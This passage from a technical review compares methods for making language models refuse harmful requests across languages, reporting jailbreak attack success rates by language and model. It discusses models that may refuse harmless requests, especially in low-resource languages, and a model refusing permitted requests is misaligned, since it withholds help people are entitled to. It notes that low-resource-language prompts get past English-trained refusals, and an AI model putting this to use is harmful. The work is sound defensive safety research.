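DPO transferred well to five of the six languages but failed in Swahili, where on-policy MSD cut the rate from 69.5% to 4.1%. MPO transferred to Swahili better than DPO did, but it made the model less safe in Thai and in Bengali, one of its training languages, where the rate rose from 14.0% to 22.2%. MPO may be able to do better than this, since Zhao and colleagues had each model write its own refusals and trained on all the languages they tested.

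Qin and colleagues also found evidence of transfer in their internal measurements. In Llama-3-8B, training reduced the divergence between student and teacher by 34% in the four training languages and by 30% in the six held-out ones. In Qwen3-8B, the reductions were 39% and 33%. But Qwen3-8B's attack success rate in Swahili stayed above 60%, mostly because of invalid responses.

Part of Llama-3's improvement in Swahili may also be a drop in invalid responses. Qin and colleagues report that such responses were negligible outside the Qwen models. But in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the same untrained Llama on the same prompts and counted only unsafe responses. Their average across Bengali, Swahili and Javanese was 20%, compared with 41% for Qin and colleagues. Invalid responses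 could explain much of the difference. The instructions to Qin and colleagues' judge also don't mention the language of the answer, so an English refusal to a Swahili prompt could count as safe.

MSD's lead over the alternatives depends partly on which model judges the answers. Qin and colleagues had two newer models, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, judge the responses to a second set of prompts, taken from PKU-SafeRLHF. On Qwen3-8B, GPT-4o had scored SDRRL at 9.1%, off-policy MSD at 6.5% and on-policy MSD at 7.6%. GPT-5.5 scored SDRRL at 4.6%, between on-policy MSD at 4.2% and off-policy MSD at 4.8%. On Llama-3-8B, GPT-5.5 scored rDPO at 1.4%, also between the two versions of MSD. By every judge's scores, MSD made both models much safer than they were before training.

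The more robust difference is in how the training affects the model's other abilities. On-policy MSD left Llama-3's accuracy on MMMLU unchanged at 48%, while rDPO cut it to 23% and supervised fine-tuning to 18%. Qwen3's accuracy in grade-school mathematics even rose from 65% to 74%, though probably not because its reasoning improved. Before training, it scored 52% in English and 84% in Spanish on the same problems, which suggests that it was losing marks in English for something like the format of its answers.

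Neither exam measures whether the model now refuses too much. Most XSafety prompts are requests or situations that call for caution, so a student model could lower its loss partly by becoming more cautious about everything. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the teacher model may refuse too often but do not report refusal rates for harmless requests.

### What the teacher needs to see

A simpler design would show the teacher a good refusal and let the student learn from that. Earlier self-distillation methods give the teacher a correct answer in this way. Qin and colleagues compared this with their own design, and also tried the English prompt and the instruction separately. The table gives average attack success rates (ASR) on MultiJail and accuracy on MMMLU after on-policy training, in percent:

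| What the teacher sees besides the target-language prompt | Llama-3-8B ASR | Llama-3-8B MMMLU | Qwen3-8B ASR | Qwen3-8B MMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (No training) | 21.2 | 48.2 | 21.7 | 64.7 |
| A ready-made refusal | 11.6 | 18.6 | 11.7 | 66.7 |
| English prompt | 7.0 | 30.3 | 15.6 | 66.2 |
| Instruction to reason in English | 8.0 | 34.6 | 11.6 | 67.2 |
| English prompt and instruction | 2.0 | 48.2 | 10.0 | 66.8 |

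Ready-made refusals cut Llama-3's MMMLU accuracy from 48% to 19%. Qin and colleagues suggest that these refusals reveal the answer, so the student learns a shortcut instead of learning to recognize harm. This is plausible, since a teacher can copy a refusal without processing the request.

But that can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3 also lost 14 to 18 points when the teacher saw only the English prompt or only the instruction, neither of which contains a refusal. Qwen3 lost nothing under any condition. Supervised fine-tuning and most of the preference methods also lowered Llama-3's accuracy, so the model seems easy to damage in this set-up, and the full design happens to avoid the damage. Developers who adapt MSD to another model should measure general ability after every change to the teacher's prompt.

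The teacher also has to stay fixed. Some self-distillation methods let it follow the student slowly, with an update after each training step:

$$\theta_T \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\theta_T + \alpha\,\theta_S$$

$\theta_T$ and $\theta_S$ are the weights of the teacher and the student. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the original weights make up less than half of the teacher after 14 updates. With $\alpha = 0.01$, that takes 69. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

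| Update rate $\alpha$ | ASR on MultiJail | ASR on PKU-SafeRLHF | MMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (frozen) | 10.0 | 7.6 | 66.8 |
| 0.01 | 12.0 | 6.7 | 65.6 |
| 0.02 | 14.7 | 6.7 | 64.6 |
| 0.05 | 35.5 | 22.2 | 58.5 |

At the highest rate, the model was less safe on MultiJail than with no training (21.7%). MPO failed in a similar way without a fixed English margin, because training can also close the gap by making the better behaviour worse.

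### English or Chinese as the anchor

Qwen3 learned from a great deal of Chinese text, and before this training it was safer in Chinese (6.3% attack success rate on MultiJail) than in English (13.7%). Chinese therefore looks like the better anchor. Qin and colleagues tested this by giving the teacher the Chinese prompt and telling it to reason in Chinese.

English was a better anchor than Chinese in all four comparisons. On MultiJail, where lower is better, the on-policy version scored 10.0% with English and 11.8% with Chinese, and the off-policy version scored 9.9% and 10.7%. The differences on PKU-SafeRLHF were about two points. Training with the Chinese anchor still beat the best of the other methods on MultiJail, and the two anchors preserved general ability about equally well.

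Zhao and colleagues found the opposite with MPO, where Chinese was the better anchor for Qwen2.5. The two experiments used different models and training data, but the methods also use the anchor differently. MPO uses only the safety margin from the anchor language. MSD has the model reason in the anchor language about a prompt in another language, then answer in the prompt's language. A model may do this better in English even if its Chinese refusals are more reliable, so a low attack success rate in a language doesn't by itself make it the best anchor for self-distillation. Evaluating the teacher's answers in the target languages with each candidate anchor would be a more direct test and requires no training.

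Qin and colleagues compared only two languages, both high-resource, on a single model. Nobody has tested whether a related language, such as Indonesian for Javanese, would work better.

### What "no response data" leaves to pay for

Qin and colleagues put the cost of generating response data at zero for MSD, $450 for SDRRL, $650 for supervised fine-tuning and $1,200 for preference methods. These costs are fees for using GPT-4o to write or translate the answers. Developers could avoid them by running an open model themselves, but the answers may be worse. When Qin and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Qwen3-32B as the source of the answers, MPO's attack success rate on PKU-SafeRLHF rose from 9.1% to 13.0%.

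Qin and colleagues state that the zero leaves out the cost of the translated prompts. They could use XSafety for free because its creators had already paid for professional translation, with two rounds of proofreading. For a language that XSafety doesn't cover, developers would have to translate 2,800 prompts to match the original set. Machine translation of 2,800 prompts of 100 characters each would cost $5.60 at two cents per thousand characters, the price in Yong and colleagues' experiment. Having fluent speakers check the translations accounts for most of the expense.

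It is unknown how carefully the translations used in MSD need to be checked. Qin and colleagues warn that poor translations can weaken the result, but they didn't train on unchecked ones. A mistranslation could be particularly harmful in MSD because the teacher receives the English prompt while the student receives the translation. If the Swahili version of a prompt has lost its harmful meaning, the teacher may still refuse, and the student then learns to refuse a harmless sentence.

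The Llama-3 results suggest that developers can avoid most of this expense. If training on four languages makes the model safe in Swahili, developers need Swahili prompts only for testing, and a few hundred will do. For models like Qwen3, whose answers in Swahili are often incoherent, translated safety prompts are unlikely to be enough anyway.

Generating answers during training also takes computing time. For Llama-3-8B on a single processor, one pass through the training prompts took 2.1 hours with on-policy MSD and 1.35 hours with DPO. For Qwen3-8B, whose answers are longer, it took 3.0 hours with MSD and 1.55 hours with DPO. MSD still did better when training time was equal. After 30 minutes, the success rate of MultiJail attacks on Llama-3 was 2.7% with MSD and 11.1% with DPO.

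Like MPO, MSD needs a safe anchor, and the model must also be able to follow the teacher's instructions. Qin and colleagues warn that the student may otherwise copy or even amplify the teacher's failures.

### Learning from a different model's refusals

Developers whose model has weak English refusals might instead distil from a safer model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning three smaller models on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 XSafety prompts in ten languages. Afterwards, all three gave unsafe answers more often on MultiJail. The rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma-2-2B, from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B, and from 12.5% to 13.9% for Llama-3-8B, though the Llama increase could be chance.

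They trace part of the problem to the kind of answer used for training. A judge model classed a third of o1-mini's answers as "boundary" cases, which discuss a sensitive subject carefully instead of simply declining. A small model may learn from these to discuss the subject, but not to do it carefully. Training on the simple refusals alone lowered the unsafe rate to 5.9% for Llama-3 and 4.0% for Qwen3, but Gemma's rate, at 12.0%, was still higher than before training. Accuracy in grade-school mathematics fell by 4 to 9 points in every case, with or without the boundary answers.

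Refusals may not have to come from the model itself, though. When Qin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 on GPT-4o's safe answers to XSafety prompts, the attack success rate on MultiJail fell from 21.2% to 8.5%. GPT-4o had instructions to refuse unsafe questions, so its answers were probably closer to the simple refusals. But in both studies, Llama-3 lost some of its general ability when fine-tuned on another model's text.

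A larger teacher does less harm when it supplies probabilities instead of finished text, but it isn't clearly better than the model's own English. Qin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on its own answers with Qwen3-32B as the teacher and reached 12.1% on MultiJail. The 8B model reached 10.0% with itself as the teacher and the English prompt in view.

### Later work in mathematics

Most of the follow-up research in 2026 applies the same idea to mathematics, where answers are easy to check. In *Crosslingual On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multilingual Reasoning*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the teacher the English version of a problem and an English solution, while the student sees only the problem in an African language. After training on 500 problems translated into 17 languages, Qwen3-8B solved 23.6% of test problems at least once in 12 attempts, up from 19.4% before training. With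 reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers, it solved 19.2%.

The gains varied by language. The share rose from 16% to 28% in Zulu, but only from 3.6% to 4.0% in Igbo, where the model is very weak. The two larger models peaked after a few updates and then got worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that the teacher's weak command of these languages limits how much it can teach. Because performance can peak early, developers using MSD on such languages should test the model often during training and keep the best version.

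Supplying the solution did no obvious harm here, but supplying a refusal damaged Llama-3. One difference is that a worked solution contains reasoning specific to the problem, while refusals to different prompts are much alike.

Other researchers have questioned how to choose the tokens that matter. Wang, Liu and Huang (2026), in *RP-OPSD*, argue that a teacher's confidence and its disagreement with the student are both crude signals, and MSD's weights combine the two. They compare the teacher's predictions with and without the English solution:

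$$a_i = D_{\text{KL}}\big(q^{+}_i\,\|\,q^{-}_i\big)$$

Here $q^{+}_i$ is the teacher's next-token distribution with the solution in its context, and $q^{-}_i$ is its distribution without the solution. A large $a_i$ means the solution changed the teacher's prediction, so the student should match the teacher there. Elsewhere, training keeps the student close to a frozen copy of the original model to preserve its ability in the language.

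On problems in 12 African languages, Qwen3-4B solved 26.8% with this method, 22.7% with weights based on the teacher's confidence and 21.6% with equal weights. In a Swahili test with the 1.7B model, the researchers distilled only a fifth of the tokens. Choosing the tokens with the highest $a_i$ gave 26.0%, choosing at random gave 20.8%, and choosing those with the lowest gave 15.6%. The equivalent for safety would be to compare the teacher with and without the English prompt, which would pick out the tokens where that prompt makes the model refuse.

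*DuDi* (2026) varies the student's side instead, asking it to answer in a randomly chosen language other than that of the training example.

A problem described in November affects on-policy training directly. Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Teach*, found that even a frozen teacher starts to follow the student's mistakes as the answer grows. In one Korean example, the student keeps writing that a dodecagon has ten sides. The first two times, the teacher's prediction corrects this to twelve. By the 314th token, the teacher also predicts ten, although it has the correct solution in view. To track this, they calculate

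$$C_i = \exp\left(\frac{1}{i-1}\sum_{s=1}^{i-1}\log\frac{p_T(y_s)}{p_S(y_s)}\right)$$

where $p_T(y_s)$ and $p_S(y_s)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the token the student wrote. If the teacher typically finds the student's tokens half as likely as the student does, $C_i$ is 0.5. It approaches 1 as the two come to agree, and this happened earlier in low-resource languages.

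Agreement can be harmless, since the student may be right. Cho and colleagues therefore cut the answer at the point where $C_i$ stays above a threshold and have the teacher finish it. They train on the part before the cut only if the teacher reaches the correct result. On hard problems in ten languages, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy was 25.1%, compared with 22.5% for the best alternative.

The same drift could weaken on-policy safety training. If the student has already written two paragraphs of a harmful Swahili answer, the teacher may continue it instead of returning to a refusal. Longer answers would make this more likely. Qwen3-8B's answers in training averaged 458 tokens, compared with 136 for Llama-3-8B, and Qwen3-8B was the only one of Qin and colleagues' four models for which the on-policy version didn't beat the off-policy one on MultiJail. This is a single case, and it could have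 other causes, such as Qwen3-8B's poor Swahili. Developers could check for drift by having the teacher continue partial harmful answers of different lengths and recording how often it still refuses.

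## Making parallel prompts look alike inside the model

Multi-Lingual Consistency (MLC) needs only translated prompts, whereas MPO and self-distillation train on answers in the target language, which a translator or the model has to write. Bu and colleagues add MLC to ordinary English safety training as an extra loss that makes the hidden states of a prompt and its translations point in the same direction. If the model represents a Swahili request much as it represents the English one, refusals learned in English should apply to both. Oppong and colleagues found that prompts in four African languages keep little of the English refusal direction, a gap that MLC is meant to close.

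### Rewarding a single shared direction

For each training prompt, the model reads the English version and its translations. The method takes the hidden state of the last prompt token in each language, because by then the model has read the whole request but has not begun to answer. A linear projection, trained along with the model, turns each hidden state into a shorter vector. The method then scales these vectors to length 1 and puts them side by side in a matrix:

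$$r^{(\ell)} = W h^{(\ell)} + b, \qquad z^{(\ell)} = \frac{r^{(\ell)}}{\|r^{(\ell)}\|}, \qquad Z = \big[z^{(1)}, \dots, z^{(n)}\big]$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state for language $\ell$, $n$ is the number of languages, and $W$ and $b$ are the weights and bias of the projection.

The singular values of $Z$ describe how its vectors are spread over different directions. The first, $\sigma_1$, is the square root of the sum of the vectors' squared components along a single direction, chosen to make that sum as large as possible. The second, $\sigma_2$, is calculated the same way but using only directions at right angles to the first, and so on. If ten vectors of length 1 lie on a single line, $\sigma_1$ is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.16, and the rest are zero. If they are all at right angles to each other, all ten singular values are 1.

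A standard theorem links this to the aim of the method. Suppose we replace $Z$ with the closest matrix $\tilde Z$ whose vectors all lie on one line. The squared error is

$$\|Z - \tilde Z\|^2 = \sum_{i=2}^{n}\sigma_i^2 = n - \sigma_1^2$$

The second step holds because the squares of the singular values always add up to $n$ when the vectors have length 1. Making $\sigma_1$ larger therefore brings the vectors closer to a single line. Bu and colleagues turn this into a loss that is small when $\sigma_1$ is much larger than the others:

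$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLC}} = -\log\frac{e^{\sigma_1/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\sigma_j/\tau}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}^{\text{en}}_{\text{safe}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLC}}$$

Training averages $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLC}}$ over the prompts. The constant $\tau$ is called the temperature, and $\mathcal{L}^{\text{en}}_{\text{safe}}$ is a loss such as DPO on English pairs.

With two languages, the singular values depend only on the cosine $c$ of the angle between the two vectors. They are $\sqrt{1+|c|}$ and $\sqrt{1-|c|}$:

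| Cosine | $\sigma_1$ | $\sigma_2$ | Loss at $\tau = 1$ | Loss at $\tau = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 1.38 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.001 |
| −0.9 | 1.38 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.005 |

At the lower temperature, the loss almost vanishes once the cosine similarity reaches 0.9, so further training does little to push the languages closer together. Bu and colleagues found that higher temperatures made the model safer but hurt its general ability in other languages. They recommend 0.2 as a compromise.

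The MLC loss treats all languages alike. When the cosine is positive, the dominant direction for two languages lies halfway between them, so each update turns the English vector as far as the Swahili one. MPO and self-distillation both broke down when researchers let the English target move during training. MLC has no frozen copy of the model's English behaviour, so only the English safety loss stops English from drifting towards the weaker languages. That loss was enough for Qwen2.5-7B, whose English safety rate was 99.4% with or without MLC. In the 1.5B model, however, adding MLC lowered the English rate from 98.9% to 95.6%, a difference of six prompts out of 180.

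### Swahili rises from 7% to 93%

Bu and colleagues added MLC to the English-only DPO described earlier, using GPT-4o to translate the prompts into nine other languages. For comparison, they trained the same models with MPO on translations of the whole pairs. The table shows the safety rates in percent on the same 180 test prompts as before. It omits Chinese, Russian, Japanese and Arabic, where both models reached at least 96% with MLC.

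| Test language | Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | Qwen2.5-7B, MPO | Qwen2.5-7B, DPO + MLC | Gemma-2-9B, DPO | Gemma-2-9B, DPO + MLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.4 | 81.1 | 99.4 | 95.0 | 98.3 |
| Bengali | 70.6 | 77.2 | 95.0 | 92.0 | 95.6 |
| Swahili | 7.2 | 4.4 | 92.8 | 90.9 | 95.6 |
| Urdu | 50.6 | 70.6 | 92.8 | 92.5 | 97.2 |
| Pashto | 30.0 | 59.4 | 91.1 | 48.7 | 95.0 |
| Kurdish | 17.2 | 42.8 | 97.2 | 16.6 | 95.0 |
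| Average of all ten | 66.4 | 65.5 | 95.9 | 81.5 | 96.5 |

(The published average for Gemma with MLC is 96.8%, slightly more than its ten rates give.)

MLC brought every language above 90%, and the differences between languages nearly disappeared. Bu and colleagues measure those differences with the variance, the average squared distance of the ten rates from their mean. For Qwen2.5-7B with MLC, it is

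$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{\ell}\big(S^{(\ell)} - 95.94\big)^2 = 7.3$$

in squared percentage points, where $S^{(\ell)}$ is the safety rate in language $\ell$. The paper's tables use units of 100 squared points, which makes this 0.07. One table does print 0.07, but another prints 0.70 for the same ten rates, which must be a slip. The standard deviation fell from 35 points with DPO alone to 2.7 with MLC.

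English-only DPO helped Swahili less in larger Qwen models, but MLC worked at every size. With MLC, the average safety rate across the ten languages was 94.1% at 1.5B, 92.4% at 3B and 95.9% at 7B. The Swahili rates at those sizes were 91.7%, 85.6% and 92.8%.

The gains also extended to languages that were not in the training data. On MultiJail, Qwen2.5-7B's average attack success rate in Korean, Italian, Javanese, Thai and Vietnamese was 8.1% before training, 3.6% after English-only DPO and 0.5% with MLC. For Gemma-2, the figures were 4.1%, 2.8% and 0.4%. This is a fairly easy test, since neither model did very badly in any of the five languages before training. Qwen's highest rate was 10.2%, in Javanese. Bu and colleagues did not hold out a language like Kurdish, in which the models gave safe answers less than a fifth of the time before training.

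A low attack success rate on MultiJail also doesn't prove that the answers make sense. After MPO training, Qwen's rate in Swahili was 0.3% on MultiJail, but only 4.4% of its Swahili answers to the 180 other prompts counted as safe. The model most likely wrote nonsense, which the MultiJail judge could label invalid instead of unsafe. With MLC, the Swahili answers did well on both tests, so most were probably coherent.

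The answers judged safe on Swahili prompts may not have been in Swahili. Bu and colleagues report that after training with MLC, the model often answers in English when prompted in a low-resource language. Their instructions to the judge don't mention the language of the answer, so an English refusal would count as safe. It would be a bigger problem if the model also answered harmless questions in English. The paper doesn't report what share of answers were in the right language, which developers would need to know before using the method.

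### Cost, and other ways to train on English

MLC adds little data because only the prompts need translating. English-only DPO used about 0.59 million tokens, and the translated prompts brought the total to about 1.8 million. Bu and colleagues put MPO at about 15 million tokens and a method they label LDR, presumably SDRRL, at about 64 million. The MPO figure probably overstates how much data the method needs, since it worked with only 700 pairs in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

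Translation quality hardly affected safety. When Bu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's translations with NLLB's, the average safety rate went from 95.9% to 96.8%. They then damaged 30% of GPT-4o's sentences by cutting them short or inserting random characters or unrelated text, and the rate was still 96.6%. Worse translations did reduce general ability in other languages. On MMMLU-lite, a shortened version of the multilingual exam, accuracy was 52.7% with GPT-4o's translations, 47.8% with NLLB's and 45.8% with the damaged ones. It was 55.2% without any safety training.

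MLC also improved multilingual safety when Bu and colleagues combined it with supervised fine-tuning, SimPO or ORPO instead of DPO. The improvement was larger with DPO and SimPO than with supervised fine-tuning and ORPO. They conclude that MLC transfers whatever safety the English training produces to other languages and cannot make up for weak English training.

### Ways to satisfy the loss without making the model safer

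The last row of the cosine table shows a flaw in the objective. Vectors that point in opposite directions lie on the same line, so the loss is as low at a cosine of −0.9 as at 0.9. If a prompt and its translation started out with a negative cosine, training would push them further apart. In practice this doesn't seem to happen. Bu and colleagues mapped the average similarity between each pair of languages over 20 test prompts. After training with MLC it was uniformly high, while opposite vectors would have given negative values. They also tried a loss that rules out opposite vectors by rewarding a high cosine for every pair of languages:

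$$\mathcal{L}_{\cos} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\Big(1 - \cos\big(z^{(i)}, z^{(j)}\big)\Big)$$

It made the model slightly safer than the singular-value loss, with an average safety rate of 98.1%, but lowered accuracy on MMMLU-lite to 45.9%.

Training can also lower the loss by changing only the projection, leaving the language model as it was. Suppose that after multiplication by $W$, the English prompt is at (1, 0) and the Swahili one at (0, 1), so their cosine is zero. If training raises the bias $b$ to (10, 10), the vectors become (11, 10) and (10, 11), and their cosine is 0.995. The loss at $\tau = 1$ falls from 0.69 to 0.23, close to its minimum. Developers discard the projection after training, so they would lose all of this improvement.

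The large safety gains show that training did not rely on this shortcut alone. A more direct check is to remove the projection and apply the loss to the hidden states themselves, which leaves no bias to exploit. Bu and colleagues did this, and also tried an autoencoder, a small network that compresses the hidden state and has to be able to reconstruct it. All figures are percentages for Qwen2.5-7B:

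| Training | Average safety rate | Swahili safety rate | MMMLU-lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 66.4 | 7.2 | 54.6 |
| MLC with linear projection | 95.9 | 92.8 | 52.7 |
| MLC without projection | 98.1 | 91.1 | 47.4 |
| MLC with autoencoder | 83.2 | 58.9 | 47.4 |

Without the projection, the model was a little safer on average but much worse at the multilingual exam. Bu and colleagues describe the linear projection as a softer constraint. It may be softer partly because of the shortcut, in which the projection absorbs some of the loss and the model has to change less.

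The most serious gap in the objective is that it has no term that keeps harmless requests distinct from harmful ones. The loss compares a request only with its own translations, so a model that represented every prompt in every language by the same vector would satisfy it perfectly. Only the English safety loss is left to separate the two kinds of request, and the English data provide little signal for this. Bu and colleagues kept only pairs in which the preferred answer is safe and the dispreferred one is unsafe. A needless refusal is safe, so it never appears as the dispreferred answer, and no pair trains the model to avoid it.

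This matters most in the languages that MLC is meant to help. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) measures how well hidden states separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. It uses AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher harmfulness score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing. When the harmless prompts closely resembled the harmful ones, AUROC fell by less than 0.04 in high-resource languages and by 0.20 to 0.42 in low-resource languages. In Swahili, a model may therefore struggle to tell a question about mailing a parcel safely from one about mailing a dangerous substance, even if it has no difficulty in English.

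MLC could in principle fix this by moving each Swahili prompt towards its own English translation, or it could teach the model to refuse most Swahili prompts. The experiment with damaged translations makes the second possibility harder to dismiss. Truncated sentences and unrelated text made no difference to safety, but they should have weakened the result if training matched the meaning of each request. Bu and colleagues also write that the model blocks harmful queries in low-resource languages partly because it is unsure what they mean. If so, it would also refuse harmless queries when it is unsure what they mean.

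Exam scores don't measure whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, and Bu and colleagues did not test this. They have released their code, training data and settings for both Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, so other researchers could run that test fairly easily. If the models do refuse such requests, an obvious remedy is to add harmless prompts to the training data, with helpful English answers preferred over refusals, and to apply the consistency loss to their translations as well.

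### Late layers for safety, middle layers for language

In their main experiments, Bu and colleagues applied the loss to the hidden states from the model's last layer. To test this choice, they also trained Qwen2.5-7B with the loss applied at other depths. The safety rate rose as they moved the loss to later layers and levelled off near the end. Accuracy on MMMLU-lite was highest with middle-to-late layers and dropped with the last one. English exam scores barely changed at any depth.

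This fits the three-stage account of multilingual models. Translations already have similar representations at the semantic bottleneck (layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B), so aligning them there should disturb the model less than aligning them in the last layer, where they need to differ.

The last layer's role may also explain both the strong safety results and the answers in English. Its hidden state at the end of the prompt determines the first token of the answer. If the Swahili and English prompts produce nearly the same state, the model will tend to start both answers with the same word, such as the "I'm" of "I'm sorry", and then probably continue in English. If the states were matched at a middle layer instead, the model would still have several layers left to turn a shared refusal into Swahili words. Bu and colleagues don't report the language of the answers for each layer, so this explanation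 is untested.

Choosing the weight $\lambda$ involves a similar trade-off. Safety peaked at a weight of about 0.8, but accuracy on MMMLU-lite declined at that weight and above. Weights of 0.2 to 0.4 made the model safer and raised its accuracy above that of the untrained model. The effect on accuracy also varies between models. With the main settings, which use the last layer, accuracy on MMMLU-lite fell from 55.2% to 52.7% for Qwen2.5-7B but rose from 49.3% to 54.6% for Gemma-2-9B. Bu and colleagues attribute the difference to Gemma's stronger multilingual ability.

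For a language the model writes well, developers could start with a layer near the bottleneck and a low weight, then move to later layers only if too many harmful answers remain. If the model writes the language badly, an English refusal from aligning the last layer may be the best available result.

### A less even result in models that read images

Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *One Anchor for All*, used MLC as a baseline for their own method, which gives an outside check on it. They trained three models that accept both images and text, using data in Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese and Spanish. They then tested the models in those languages and in Arabic, Finnish, Norwegian and Russian. In some test items the harm was mainly in the image, and in others mainly in the text. These are average attack success rates before and after training with MLC, in percent:

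| Model | Harm mainly in | Six training languages | Four held-out languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Image | 29.8 → 10.6 | 30.5 → 5.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Text | 26.8 → 10.6 | 33.0 → 8.9 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | Image | 24.0 → 14.1 | 23.0 → 14.4 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | Text | 14.7 → 5.0 | 18.6 → 9.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Image | 27.7 → 17.2 | 35.2 → 24.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Text | 18.4 → 10.1 | 21.3 → 14.6 |

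MLC lowered every average, including those for held-out languages, but did not make the languages equally safe. After training, Qwen3-VL's rate on harmful images was 6% with English prompts and 27% with French ones. Llama's rate on images fell from 30% to 12% in Russian but only from 28% to 23% in Finnish. All ten languages have far more web text than Swahili, so a lack of pretraining text can't explain gaps of this size.

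One possible reason is that MLC aligns prompts with the same meaning, while much of the harm in these tests comes from pictures. But gaps remained even when the harm was in the text, where Qwen3-VL's rate was 4% in English and 16% in Japanese. Shi and colleagues were also comparing MLC with their own method, and may have tuned MLC less carefully than Bu and colleagues did.

The measured size of the remaining problem depends heavily on which model judges the answers. Averaged over all ten languages, Qwen3-VL with MLC had an attack success rate on images of about 20% when judged by Qwen-Guard, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, and 5.9% when judged by Llama-Guard, a similar classifier from Meta. Shi and colleagues had people check a sample of Qwen-Guard's classifications, and the reviewers agreed with 93% of them.

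### Training a prompt instead of the model

Developers can make a model represent translations of a prompt more similarly without changing its weights. They often place a safety prompt before each user's request, telling the model, for example, to be helpful and avoid harmful content. A soft prompt replaces the words of such an instruction with vectors that training can adjust freely, so it need not match any real text. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduce a method called MCD in *Multilingual Collaborative Defense for Large Language Models*. It trains a soft prompt with a term that resembles MLC and leaves the model itself frozen.

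The training data consist of 100 harmful and 100 harmless English questions in matched pairs. Both questions in a pair begin with "How to" and the same verb, and only the rest decides whether the request is harmful. Li and colleagues translate them into Danish, Korean, Greek and Irish, and minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_h + \mathcal{L}_r + \alpha\sum_{i=1}^{n} d\Big(x^{(i)},\ \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}x^{(j)}\Big) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_U$$

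Here $x^{(i)}$ is the last layer's hidden state at the last token of the input in language $i$, and $d$ is a distance. The third term pulls each language towards the average of the others. Training uses each language in turn as the central one, so English is not a fixed target here either. The term $\mathcal{L}_U$ limits how much training changes the parts of the hidden state unrelated to refusal and harm. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 0.001.

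The first two terms supply what MLC lacks. Li and colleagues fit a function $f_r$ that estimates from a hidden state whether the model will refuse. With $\Delta$ for the change in this estimate since the start of training, the refusal loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_r = -\,y\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-y)\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)$$

where $y$ is 1 for a harmful question and 0 for a harmless one, and $\sigma$ is again the function that maps numbers to between 0 and 1. If the soft prompt raises the estimate by 2, the loss is 0.13 for a harmful question but 2.13 for a harmless one. Training therefore can't succeed by making the model refuse everything. The loss $\mathcal{L}_h$ has the same form, with an estimate of how harmful the question is.

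Li and colleagues tested each part of the method separately, which shows how much the distance term contributes. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over the five training languages. The tests are MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 harmful questions, and the first 100 prompts of AdvBench:

| Model | Test set | Ordinary safety prompt | Soft prompt, English data | Soft prompt, five languages | With distance term (MCD) |
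|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | MaliciousInstruct | 28.2 | 24.6 | 15.6 | 4.0 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | AdvBench | 28.4 | 28.0 | 19.0 | 11.4 |
| Mistral-7B | MaliciousInstruct | 38.8 | 13.6 | 8.0 | 5.2 |
| Mistral-7B | AdvBench | 59.4 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 11.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MaliciousInstruct | 23.0 | 22.8 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AdvBench | 18.2 | 24.6 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | MaliciousInstruct | 2.2 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
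| Llama-3-8B | AdvBench | 4.0 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 1.2 |

(The paper's main results give 7.6% for MCD with OpenChat on MaliciousInstruct, but the rates for the five languages average 4.0%, which is also the figure in its ablation.)

The distance term lowered the rate in all eight rows. This is good evidence that bringing translations together helps in itself, because the soft prompts in the last two columns were trained on the same translated questions. Irish, the language with the least text, improved the most in several cases. OpenChat complied with 33% of the Irish questions in MaliciousInstruct without the term and 4% with it. However, it still complied with 33% of the Greek prompts in AdvBench with the term.

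Some of the gain carried over to held-out languages. With an ordinary safety prompt, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 10.2% of MultiJail's prompts in Italian and 8.9% in Arabic. With MCD, the rates were 5.1% and 4.4%. The soft prompt trained on English alone raised the compliance rate to 12.1% in both languages.

Li and colleagues used Llama-Guard-2 as the judge, which may make these results look better than they are. When they tested it on the harmful questions in MaliciousInstruct, it recognized 89% in English, 66% in Greek and 63% in Danish. If it misses harmful answers at similar rates, the true share of harmful answers outside English is higher than the published figures. This would affect every column of the table, though, so it doesn't explain why MCD did better than the other prompts.

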